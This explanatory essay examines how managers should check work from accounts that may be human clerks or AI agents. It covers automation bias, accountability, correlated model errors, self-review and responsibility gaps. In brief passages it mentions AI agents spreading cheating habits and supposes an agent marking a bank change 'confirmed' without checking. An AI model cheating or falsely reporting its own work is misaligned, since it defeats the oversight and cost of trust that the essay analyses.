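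Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", which sounds like a failing. But Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which summarises the research, points out that deferring can be entirely rational when the AI is more accurate than the person. Participants in these experiments had no way to know that the chatbot would be wrong so often, so their mistake was closer to not testing a source than to knowingly trusting a bad one.

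### When reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. In a 2026 comparison from West Point, the US military academy, people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative.

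Results like these are compatible with strong automation bias, because good advice is usually more common than bad. At the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people given 95 good AI recommendations and 5 bad ones would reject about 7 of the good ones and accept about 4 of the bad ones. Rejecting good advice would be the more common mistake, even though people would accept most of the bad advice.

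The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If Dana's manager wrongly blocks a genuine change of bank details, a supplier waits a few days for its money, but wrongly accepting a false one costs $48,000. A manager who treated every change as suspect would make many more mistakes but might still save the company money.

*Do as AI Say* (Gaube et al., 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to diagnostic advice when they think it came from an AI. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine examined chest X-rays alongside the advice. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong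 advice still misled them.

The experiment predates today's chatbots, but it is useful when nobody knows whether Dana is a human or an AI. A plausible note can also mislead a manager who thinks a human wrote it, so "automation bias" may be too narrow a name for the problem.

### Does it help to hold the reviewer accountable?

If reviewers are careless because checking takes effort and missing an error usually has no consequences for them, one remedy is to hold them accountable for what they miss. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again using a simulated flight task. Participants who knew they would be accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

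The experiment also suggested that people made errors of omission because their attention lapsed, and errors of commission partly because they failed to take other information into account and partly because they believed the computer's judgement was better than their own. Accountability can plausibly make someone pay attention, but it may not help a manager who reads Dana's note carefully and believes it.

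Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But telling pilots they were accountable did not have this effect. Pilots who already felt accountable may have been more careful in general, in which case a company could not get the same benefit by announcing a new policy.

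Whether accountability makes people more careful also seems to depend on what they must answer for and when they find out. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed decades of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. It works best when people know before making a decision that they will have to explain how they reached it to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. Dismissing Dana's manager after the fraud meets none of these conditions. A standing rule that approvers must be ready to explain how they verified a new bank account comes much closer to meeting them. A manager whose boss mainly asks how quickly invoices get paid is also accountable, but for speed, which discourages checking.

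In the third experiment of a more recent study, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

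Payment and feedback improved people's accuracy whether or not they had the chatbot, but did not reduce the damage that a wrong chatbot did relative to having none. Each participant also solved one problem without the chatbot. In the control group, accuracy was 42.4% on that problem and 30.7% on problems where the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 12 points. With payment and feedback, the figures were 64.2% and 45.5%, a gap of about 19 points.

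The participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback may matter more. The participants learned within seconds that they had been wrong, while Dana's manager found out only when the real supplier asked for its money, perhaps after approving dozens of other changes in the same way. Shaw and Nave did not test accountability to another person, which they leave to future research.

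### When the AI is an "employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this affects how managers review an agent's work. Wiles is at Boston University, and the other researchers work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The figures below come from their March 2026 draft, which they labelled preliminary.

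The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, three in ten of whom worked fully remotely. Of those surveyed, 31% said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their company lists AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. Workflow charts show who does which task, so some of the 23% may work for companies that have simply included software in a process diagram.

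Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an imaginary accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager must approve each payment. This is close to Dana's job, except that everybody knows Heath Ledger is software.

The researchers expected the employee label to weaken review because it changes whose work the manager seems to be checking. Someone who drafts a budget with an AI tool is checking their own work, as they would with a spreadsheet. Someone who receives a budget from an employee is supervising another worker, and it is natural to blame that worker for mistakes. The manager still has the formal power to approve the document, but whoever prepared it effectively makes the decision. One manager described this thinking in an interview reported in Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*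 The manager's company had an agent named Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

The experiment took place about a week after the survey. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly varied the introduction:

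- An AI tool: the manager had used a generative AI tool to draft the documents.
- An AI employee: "ALEX-3", an AI that reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- A human employee: "Alex", a person who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

Of the original 1,261 managers, 857 completed this part and 813 passed an attention check.

The main measure of accuracy combined two things. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and recall is the share of all the errors that the manager flagged. The combined score, called F1, is

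F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if the documents contain 17 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, precision is 0.70, recall is 0.41 and F1 is 0.52. The managers' actual results were similar. Those reviewing the work of an "AI tool" averaged 0.71 for precision and 0.41 for recall, so they missed nearly six errors in ten.

Managers also decided whether to ask for another reviewer. When asking carried no penalty, almost everyone did. The researchers had expected this, so they also included a version in which a manager who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leaders and anyone else.

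### No effect on average

Across all managers, calling the AI an employee made no clear difference to any main outcome. The F1 score was 0.3 percentage points lower than with the tool label (95% confidence interval about −4.0 to +3.4), so a large average drop in accuracy is unlikely. The closest thing to an average effect was a 3-point rise in the accountability that managers assigned to the AI, which could easily be chance.

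The human label made no difference to average accuracy either. Managers who thought a person called Alex had written the documents scored within 0.1 points of those who thought a tool had written them. If Dana's manager reviews documents as these managers did, learning whether Dana is a person or a program would not, by itself, make the manager read more carefully.

The label may have had less effect because some people missed it. About a quarter of the tool group answered incorrectly when asked afterwards who had drafted the documents.

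The effects reported in the news appeared only when Wiles and colleagues separated managers whose companies already list AI agents on their org charts from other managers. The table shows how the "AI employee" label changed each outcome compared with the "AI tool" label, in percentage points.

| Outcome | All managers | Company does not list agents | Company lists agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | −0.3 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
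| Asked for further review, with stakes | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability assigned to self | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In companies that list agents, managers scored about 7 points lower with the employee label than with the tool label, a 16% drop. Requests for further review rose from 50% to 72%. Wiles and colleagues think the label matters in these companies because managers there find it believable. Managers at other companies may dismiss "AI employee" as marketing.

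HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a trade press report on the July 2026 version of the paper, gives the same 16% figure for the same group and says the title "barely" affected most managers.

### How strong is the evidence from companies that list agents?

If this group made up 23% of the 813 managers, the same share as in the survey, it contained only about 187 people, or around 60 for each introduction. Estimates from groups this small are unstable, and estimates large enough to attract attention are often exaggerated.

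The researchers' graphs also show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. To argue that listing agents matters, it isn't enough to find an effect in one group of companies. The effect must also differ from the effect in the other group. The draft gives this difference and its standard error for each outcome, so it is possible to calculate a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. For accuracy, the calculation is

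−8.4 ± 1.96 × 3.9 = −16.0 to −0.8 points

The same calculation gives an interval of 8 to 42 points for requests for further review, −20.1 to +0.4 for managers' own accountability, and −0.7 to +14.2 for the AI's. The increase in requests for review is fairly secure, and the drop in accuracy is borderline. The shifts in accountability, which are the most direct evidence about who managers think should answer for an AI's work, fall just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

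Wiles and colleagues tested about two dozen outcomes in this way and did not adjust for the number of tests. Two or three would be expected to pass their 10% threshold by chance alone. Seven passed, which is somewhat reassuring, but many of the seven are closely related. For example, any accountability points taken from the manager have to be given to another party.

It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to compare these two groups before they saw the results. They registered the experiment in January 2026, before it began, and call this their main comparison between groups. But the public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public.

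The researchers randomly assigned the label but could not randomly assign managers to companies. Companies that list agents on their charts are larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers in the study were more junior, so something other than the chart might make these managers respond differently. Wiles and colleagues checked daily AI use, working in technology and company size, and none of them reproduced the pattern. They did not report the same check for seniority. In smaller companies, however, the employee label moved about 6 points of accountability away from managers and about 6 towards the AI, whether or not the company listed agents. Charts may therefore not be the only thing that makes people inclined to blame an AI employee.

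The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. The AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and had done the drafting. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an assistant with six months' experience, whatever it is called, so the result doesn't show that the word "employee" caused the effect. The combined effect may still be what matters to companies that present agents as employees, since they probably change these things together too.

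### Passing the buck, or asking for help?

Matthew Kropp, a co-author from BCG, described the extra requests for review as "people sort of passing the buck" in an interview for *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). The design of the experiment suggests a kinder interpretation, because asking for help was the better choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors. In companies that list agents, the average manager in the tool group had caught only 37%. Asking was the right decision for most of these managers, but only half asked.

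When the AI was labeled an employee, more managers asked for someone else to review the work. The share who chose correctly whether to ask, judged by their own performance, rose by about 17 percentage points in these companies. Managers caught fewer errors with the label, but they seem to have been more willing to admit that somebody else should look.

The extra request can help a company if the second reviewer checks independently, since that may catch what the manager missed. But if the second reviewer assumes that the manager has already checked, two people will have signed the document without either reading it properly. The experiment stopped before any second review, so it can't show which is more likely. For Dana's payment, a second approver who read the same note would add little unless one of the two called the supplier.

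### How an average of zero became a headline

Many readers will know this experiment from summaries that leave out its main result. Rogelberg wrote that people in the AI employee group found fewer errors, but not that this was true only in companies that list agents. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reported that people caught 18% fewer errors, also without that restriction. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* attributes the 18% drop to "managers" in general, and a summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who ran the experiment, also leaves out the average. Krass, however, reports that the overall differences were not statistically significant.

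The 18% figure probably refers to recall, the share of errors caught, and the 16% figure to the combined F1 score. In the March draft, recall in companies that list agents fell 7.1 points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%.

Rogelberg also reported that the "AI employee" label made participants more worried about losing their jobs and less trusting of how their company would use AI. In the March draft, the experiment found no clear effect on job worries. The survey did find both attitudes among managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate, but this is a correlation, and those leaders may also be the most likely to replace people with AI.

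A company that lists AI agents on its org chart still has some reason for caution, because weak evidence from such companies points towards less careful review. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who answers for its work and setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, but they did not test either measure. The older experiments suggest that owners would check more carefully if they knew in advance that they would have to explain how they checked. For changes to bank details, the minimum standard would also have to require a call to a known number, since an owner who carefully rereads the note will approve the payment, as Dana's manager did.

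## How closely should a manager check a worker whose nature is unknown?

A manager who phoned the supplier about every invoice would probably have caught the Dana fraud, but would have had little time for anything else. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often a worker is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how good the check is. For a single routine invoice, the manager can work this out without knowing whether Dana is a person or a program. Dana's nature matters more when several accounts might make the same mistake together, or when somebody can replace the worker behind an account without telling anyone.

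### Trust that matches reliability

Calibrated trust means relying on a worker or system as much as its reliability warrants. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on how people rely on autopilots, factory controls and other machines. They define trust as an attitude towards an agent, human or machine, that someone depends on under uncertainty, so their account applies whether Dana is a human or an AI.

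Trust can be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be too coarse. If a manager thinks of every account on the team as "pretty good", large differences in reliability produce only small differences in trust, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Trust need not cover everything a worker does. The manager might reasonably rely on Dana to copy invoice totals but not to confirm bank details.

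Lee and See sort the reasons for trust into performance (what the worker has done), process (how the worker does it) and purpose (what its designer intended or, for a person, what their motives are). Dana's manager can judge only performance, and trust based on one kind of reason can be fragile. Learning whether Dana is a person or a program would mainly help the manager judge process and purpose.

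The manager can't judge calibration by counting approvals. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians who had AI advice. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but the amount by which the advice improved decisions varied widely. It is more informative to take the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and measure how often the person switched when the AI was right and held firm when it was wrong. Dana's manager reads the note before forming any opinion, so there is no first answer to compare, and the manager has to check Dana's work to find out how often Dana is wrong.

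### When a check pays

A check is worth doing when

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss per error > cost of the check

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a simpler version, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. It assumes that inspection catches every defect, so a company should inspect every item if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defect through. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing paid only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company wasted almost $0.30 per circuit by testing them all. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The error rate was 0.1%, twice the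 break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

Suppose ten worker accounts each process 20 invoices a month. A check costs $12 in staff time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,500. The break-even error rate is 12 ÷ (0.8 × 1,500), or 1%. Five of the accounts get 0.4% of invoices wrong and the other five get 3% wrong.

If the manager cannot tell the accounts apart, the best estimate of any invoice's chance of error is the average rate, 1.7%. A check then saves an average of 0.017 × 0.8 × $1,500 = $20.40 and costs $12, so the manager should check every invoice, for an average gain of $8.40 each. As the table shows, that average includes a loss on the accurate accounts.

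| Net gain per invoice | Accurate accounts (0.4%) | Error-prone accounts (3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | −$7.20 | +$24.00 | +$8.40 |
| Check only the error-prone accounts | $0 | +$24.00 | +$12.00 |

Knowing which accounts are which raises the average gain by $3.60 an invoice, or $720 a month on 200 invoices.

The same rule is much stricter for changes of bank details. If a $12 phone call catches 80% of frauds and a fraud costs $48,000, the call is worth making when more than about one change in 3,200 is fraudulent. Dana would need roughly 10,000 clean changes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that. Few accounts will build up such a record, so the manager should insist on the call whether Dana is a person or a program. Rereading the note is hardly worth any expense, because it would not have exposed the fraud.

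### A track record instead of a label

The $720 is the value of knowing which accounts make more mistakes, and it would be the same whether people, agents or a mixture ran the accurate accounts. A "human" or "AI" label helps only if it predicts errors well enough to change what the manager does. Suppose that, in a larger team with the same two error rates, agents run 70% of the accurate accounts and 30% of the error-prone ones. The average error rate would be 1.18% for the agents' accounts and 2.22% for the people's. Both figures are above 1%, so the manager would still check everything and the label would be worth nothing.

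A record of each account's past errors works better. Since the error-prone accounts make 7.5 times as many mistakes, one caught error raises the probability that an account is error-prone from 50% to 88%. Clean checks are much weaker evidence. An account needs 58 in a row before its expected error rate falls below 1%, which would take about three months at 20 invoices a month. Gathering this evidence takes no extra work, because the manager would be checking every invoice anyway.

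The manager shouldn't then stop checking completely, because about a quarter of error-prone accounts would pass 58 checks without a caught error. SPC for Excel similarly adds to Deming's rule the warning that even a company that does "no inspection" must inspect enough to know that its supplier's defect rate is stable.

Some sampling is also necessary when the rule seems to imply none. If only one account in ten were error-prone, the average error rate would be 0.66%, and a manager who followed the rule mechanically would check nothing and never find the bad accounts. An occasional random check can be worthwhile for what it reveals about the account, even if it loses money on that invoice.

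### When equal error rates are not enough

When a person and an agent have the same error rate, the difference between them stops mattering only if they also make similar kinds of error, make them independently of other workers, and respond alike to correction and penalties. It must also be the case that nobody can replace either of them without announcing it.

The kind of error a worker makes affects both the loss and the chance that a check will catch the error. Suppose a clerk and an agent each get 3% of invoices wrong, and each uncaught error costs $1,500. A check catches 80% of the clerk's errors, which are mostly typing mistakes, but only 30% of the agent's, which are plausible entries. Even if the manager checks every invoice, uncaught errors will cost an average of $9 per invoice from the clerk and $31.50 per invoice from the agent.

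Catch rates vary this much in practice, at least when the reviewer is an AI. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of the same model found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the places where the material failed to allow for its context.

### Ten clerks and ten copies

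Suppose a tax rule changes, and each of ten clerks has an independent 2% chance of misreading the new version. A clerk who misreads it gets all 20 of their invoices wrong that month, at $1,500 each. Ten copies of one AI model also have a 2% chance of misreading the rule, but they all read it the same way.

The average loss is $6,000 in both cases. There is an 18% chance that at least one clerk gets the rule wrong, but less than one chance in 1,000 that more than two do, and the chance that all ten do is effectively zero (0.02^10). The copies have a 98% chance of all getting the rule right and a 2% chance of all getting it wrong, which would cost $300,000.

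A shared mistake is also harder to notice. When one clerk misreads a rule, a colleague may see that the clerk's invoices look different and ask why, but if ten copies of an AI misread it the same way, all their invoices match.

Shared errors can be easier to find and fix when the manager knows they are shared. Checking the first few invoices from one copy tests all ten, and one correction to their common instructions can fix them all. A manager who thinks the accounts belong to ten people would miss this shortcut, and might also take agreement between the accounts as evidence that the rule was easy to follow. So knowing what the workers are can be useful even when their error rates are identical.

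Real copies are not perfectly alike. In Song's experiment, the findings of two separate sessions of the same model overlapped by only about 52%. Ten copies with different instructions or histories would probably differ more, so the 2% chance of a complete failure is a worst case. But agents can pick up habits such as cheating from one another, as a later section describes, so an error that starts in one copy may spread to others.

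### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several developers gives a company only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

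More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote had no way to identify which model was right.

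Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

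Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges on the same kinds of task. This comparison probably overstates how independent people's judgments are. The "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a majority of people could rarely be marked wrong. People who took the same training course or use the same misleading manual can also make the same mistake, and the ten clerks in the tax example were only assumed to be independent.

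For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If they are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time. That rises to about 8% if the correlation between their misses is 0.26, and to about 10% if it is 0.36.

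Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, inferring each model's verdict from its internal activity. Yet changing families made little difference to how often both models accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Using a less similar checker does not help much if that checker is also less accurate.

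In the invoice example, this correlation lowers the value of a second check. On the error-prone accounts, 0.6% of invoices still contain an error after the first check. An equally good and fully independent second check would save $7.20 an invoice. With a correlation of 0.36, it would catch only about half of the remaining errors and save about $4.60. That is still far more than the few cents an AI check might cost, but the manager shouldn't treat the second check as independent.

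### Reviewers that share a model with the author

The risk should be greatest when the same model writes and reviews the work. A company could easily do this by accident, for example if its software checks Dana's entries with the model that the staffing firm uses to produce them.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six fairly small AI models to answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. In a second test, each model judged wrong answers from all six, with their source hidden. After adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each one's mistakes were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced that answer itself.

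Shared blind spots may explain this better than favouritism does. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again from scratch, it reached the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models accepted proven corrections to their own drafts about as readily as to other models' drafts, roughly 80 to 85% of the time. A model seems to accept correction if something else finds the mistake.

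Jin and colleagues had some success with a more specific check. They turned each disputed answer into a narrow question about the image, one that could prove the answer wrong, and asked it in a session that did not include the answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. Phoning Dana's supplier is similar because it tests the claim against something other than a second opinion about the note.

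In Song's experiment, two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The experiment was small, and Song used software to judge whether a reviewer had found each error and did not check the results by hand.

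*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different reviewer can make results worse. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, each attempted 116 programming problems. Each then reviewed both sets of solutions and could rewrite them but not run the code.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
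| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own work but damaged Claude's, breaking 13 correct solutions and fixing three wrong ones. A reviewer that could only raise objections might have done less harm. For a company choosing an automated reviewer for Dana's work, these results favour picking the most accurate one available, and picking a different model when the candidates are about equally good.

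### When the worker behind the account changes

Dana's track record may no longer apply if the staffing firm replaces the clerk or the developer updates the agent, and a manager who checks less after months of good work will be slow to notice. Suppose the manager now checks one in ten of an account's 20 monthly invoices, and an error-prone worker replaces an accurate one. Each check has a 2.4% chance of catching an error, so the manager will find the first one after 21 months on average. If a bad update affected ten accounts and the manager pooled their results, finding the first error would take about two months. To pool results, the manager would need to know which accounts run the same version of the same model, which a plain "AI" label does not reveal. A later section discusses identifiers that could.

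An account's error rate can also jump while the same person is using it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) explains how with a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI. The worker chooses how often to delegate and how much effort to put into verifying the result. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who catches an error redoes the task. The worker wants to succeed but also to save effort. The employer cares more about success than the worker does, and less about the worker's effort.

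Although everyone in the model is rational and knows how accurate the AI is, workers end up in one of three patterns: they do everything by hand, delegate everything and verify it, or delegate everything and verify nothing. They don't delegate only some tasks because each extra task delegated changes their payoff by the same amount, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

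In the example that Huang and colleagues use, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. For a worker who spends 2 units of effort on doing the task by hand, their formulas give these payoffs:

| What the worker does | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
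| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates and cannot spot AI errors | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and catches 59% of AI errors | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

Both kinds of worker prefer to delegate to the AI. Compared with before the AI arrived, the good verifier becomes more valuable to the employer and the poor one less valuable. The poor verifier still delegates because doing so saves 2 units of effort and the worker personally loses only 1.4, while the employer bears most of the damage. Neither worker is lazy or biased in the model.

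A better AI can make this worse. A poor verifier who finds the task easier, and spends only 1.2 units of effort on it, does it by hand when the AI's success rate is 65% but delegates everything if the rate rises to 67%. The employer's payoff then falls from 7.1 to 5.4. So if Dana is a clerk who can't tell good AI output from bad, a small improvement in a chatbot could suddenly make Dana's work less accurate, and the manager couldn't tell from the account that anything had changed.

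Huang and colleagues' model shows that this can happen, but they leave measuring how often it does in real workplaces to future work. They show how to fit the model to data from one clinician, who diagnosed 17 of 38 cases correctly alone. With an AI that got 14 right, the clinician diagnosed 15 correctly and took about a third less time. That is the expected pattern, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Adding a penalty for heavy delegation to the model makes the switch more gradual, though workers who verify poorly still delegate too much.

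### Penalties and hidden effort

The poor verifier is an example of moral hazard, which arises when people take less care because others cannot see their effort and will bear much of the loss. A common remedy is to make them bear more of the loss themselves. In the example above, the poor verifier who spends 2 units of effort would go back to working by hand if the worker's own loss from a failure rose from 6 units to more than 12.

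This remedy works on a clerk but not on an AI agent, which has no wage or job to lose. If Dana is an agent, the moral hazard lies with whoever runs it. A staffing firm that saves money by skipping a verification step, and doesn't have to repay the $48,000, has the same reason to cut corners as the worker in the model.

A manager who doesn't know whether Dana is a clerk or an AI agent can make payment depend on whether the check was done. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible verification leads more workers to verify what they delegate. In Dana's case, the company could reject any change of bank details that lacks a record of a call to the number already on file. A clerk would then have to make the call, and whoever runs an agent would have to build the call into its process.

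## Who gets blamed when a mixed team makes a mistake?

If Dana turns out to be an AI agent, it can seem that nobody deserves blame for the lost $48,000. Software is hard to blame, and perhaps no person at the staffing firm or the company knew the note was false. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible. They disagree about whether such gaps exist. In experiments, people tend to blame a human more if the human's teammate is an AI than if the teammate is another human.

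### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, operators can usually learn from the manual what it will do, so they control it and are responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

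Sometimes nobody is responsible for a mistake. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault in this case, and society bears the cost.

He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns which terrain is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no human command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars. The error does not prove that the design was faulty either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

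An agent like Dana may not learn on the job, but Matthias's point about distance still applies. Autonomous agents act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later. He also rejects having a human expert check every result, because people build such machines partly for places where no expert is available, and a machine that always needed one would have little use.

### Did nobody control the Dana payment?

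Anyone who makes a program fill in a "confirmed" field can foresee that it will sometimes do so without confirming anything, even though nobody could have predicted that Dana would write a false note on that particular day. Fraudulent requests to change bank details are also a familiar risk.

Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical foresight because knowing how often machines fail does not guarantee that one won't fail. That seems too quick. An employer can't predict which day a clerk will skip a phone call either, but can still require a record of the call before anyone changes a bank account.

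Matthias also assumes that we can't do without these machines, which is plausible for exploring Mars but not for paying invoices. Somebody chose to let Dana edit bank details and could have chosen otherwise, so one reply is that whoever deploys the system is responsible.

Kiener discusses a demanding version of this reply in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022). On this view, a military commander can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm that autonomous weapons under their command cause. The advantage is that everyone knows whom to blame before anything goes wrong.

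But people can accept this responsibility only if they know they are deploying an AI. If Dana is an undisclosed AI agent, the staffing firm knows this but the manager does not. If Dana is a clerk who secretly uses a chatbot, only the clerk made that choice.

Other philosophers doubt that AI has created a new problem. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces the puzzle to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the puzzle reduces to one of two moral problems, depending on what kind of agency we think AI has. One is whether a group can be responsible as a group, and the other is the problem of many hands.

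### Many hands and a convenient scapegoat

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. It differs from a responsibility gap because some of them may well have had enough knowledge and control to be held responsible. It is hard to work out which ones did, and how much each contributed. In Dana's case, somebody set up the account, somebody designed a form that required a note, and the manager approved the payment.

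In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability that computers create. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise the other three. Developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, the technology industry can own software without accepting liability for it, and people can use the computer as a scapegoat, blaming it as if it were a moral actor.

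A worker account like Dana's makes scapegoating easier because nobody outside the staffing firm knows whether an AI was involved. The firm could say "the system" wrote a note that a clerk wrote, or blame a careless clerk for something an AI agent wrote. The manager couldn't disprove either claim from the account alone.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He understands responsibility as answerability, an obligation to explain and justify your conduct to the people it harmed. On his account, you are answerable for a harm, even if you weren't at fault, when you caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

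His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Unlike someone under strict legal liability, he can escape blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to answer to the parents.

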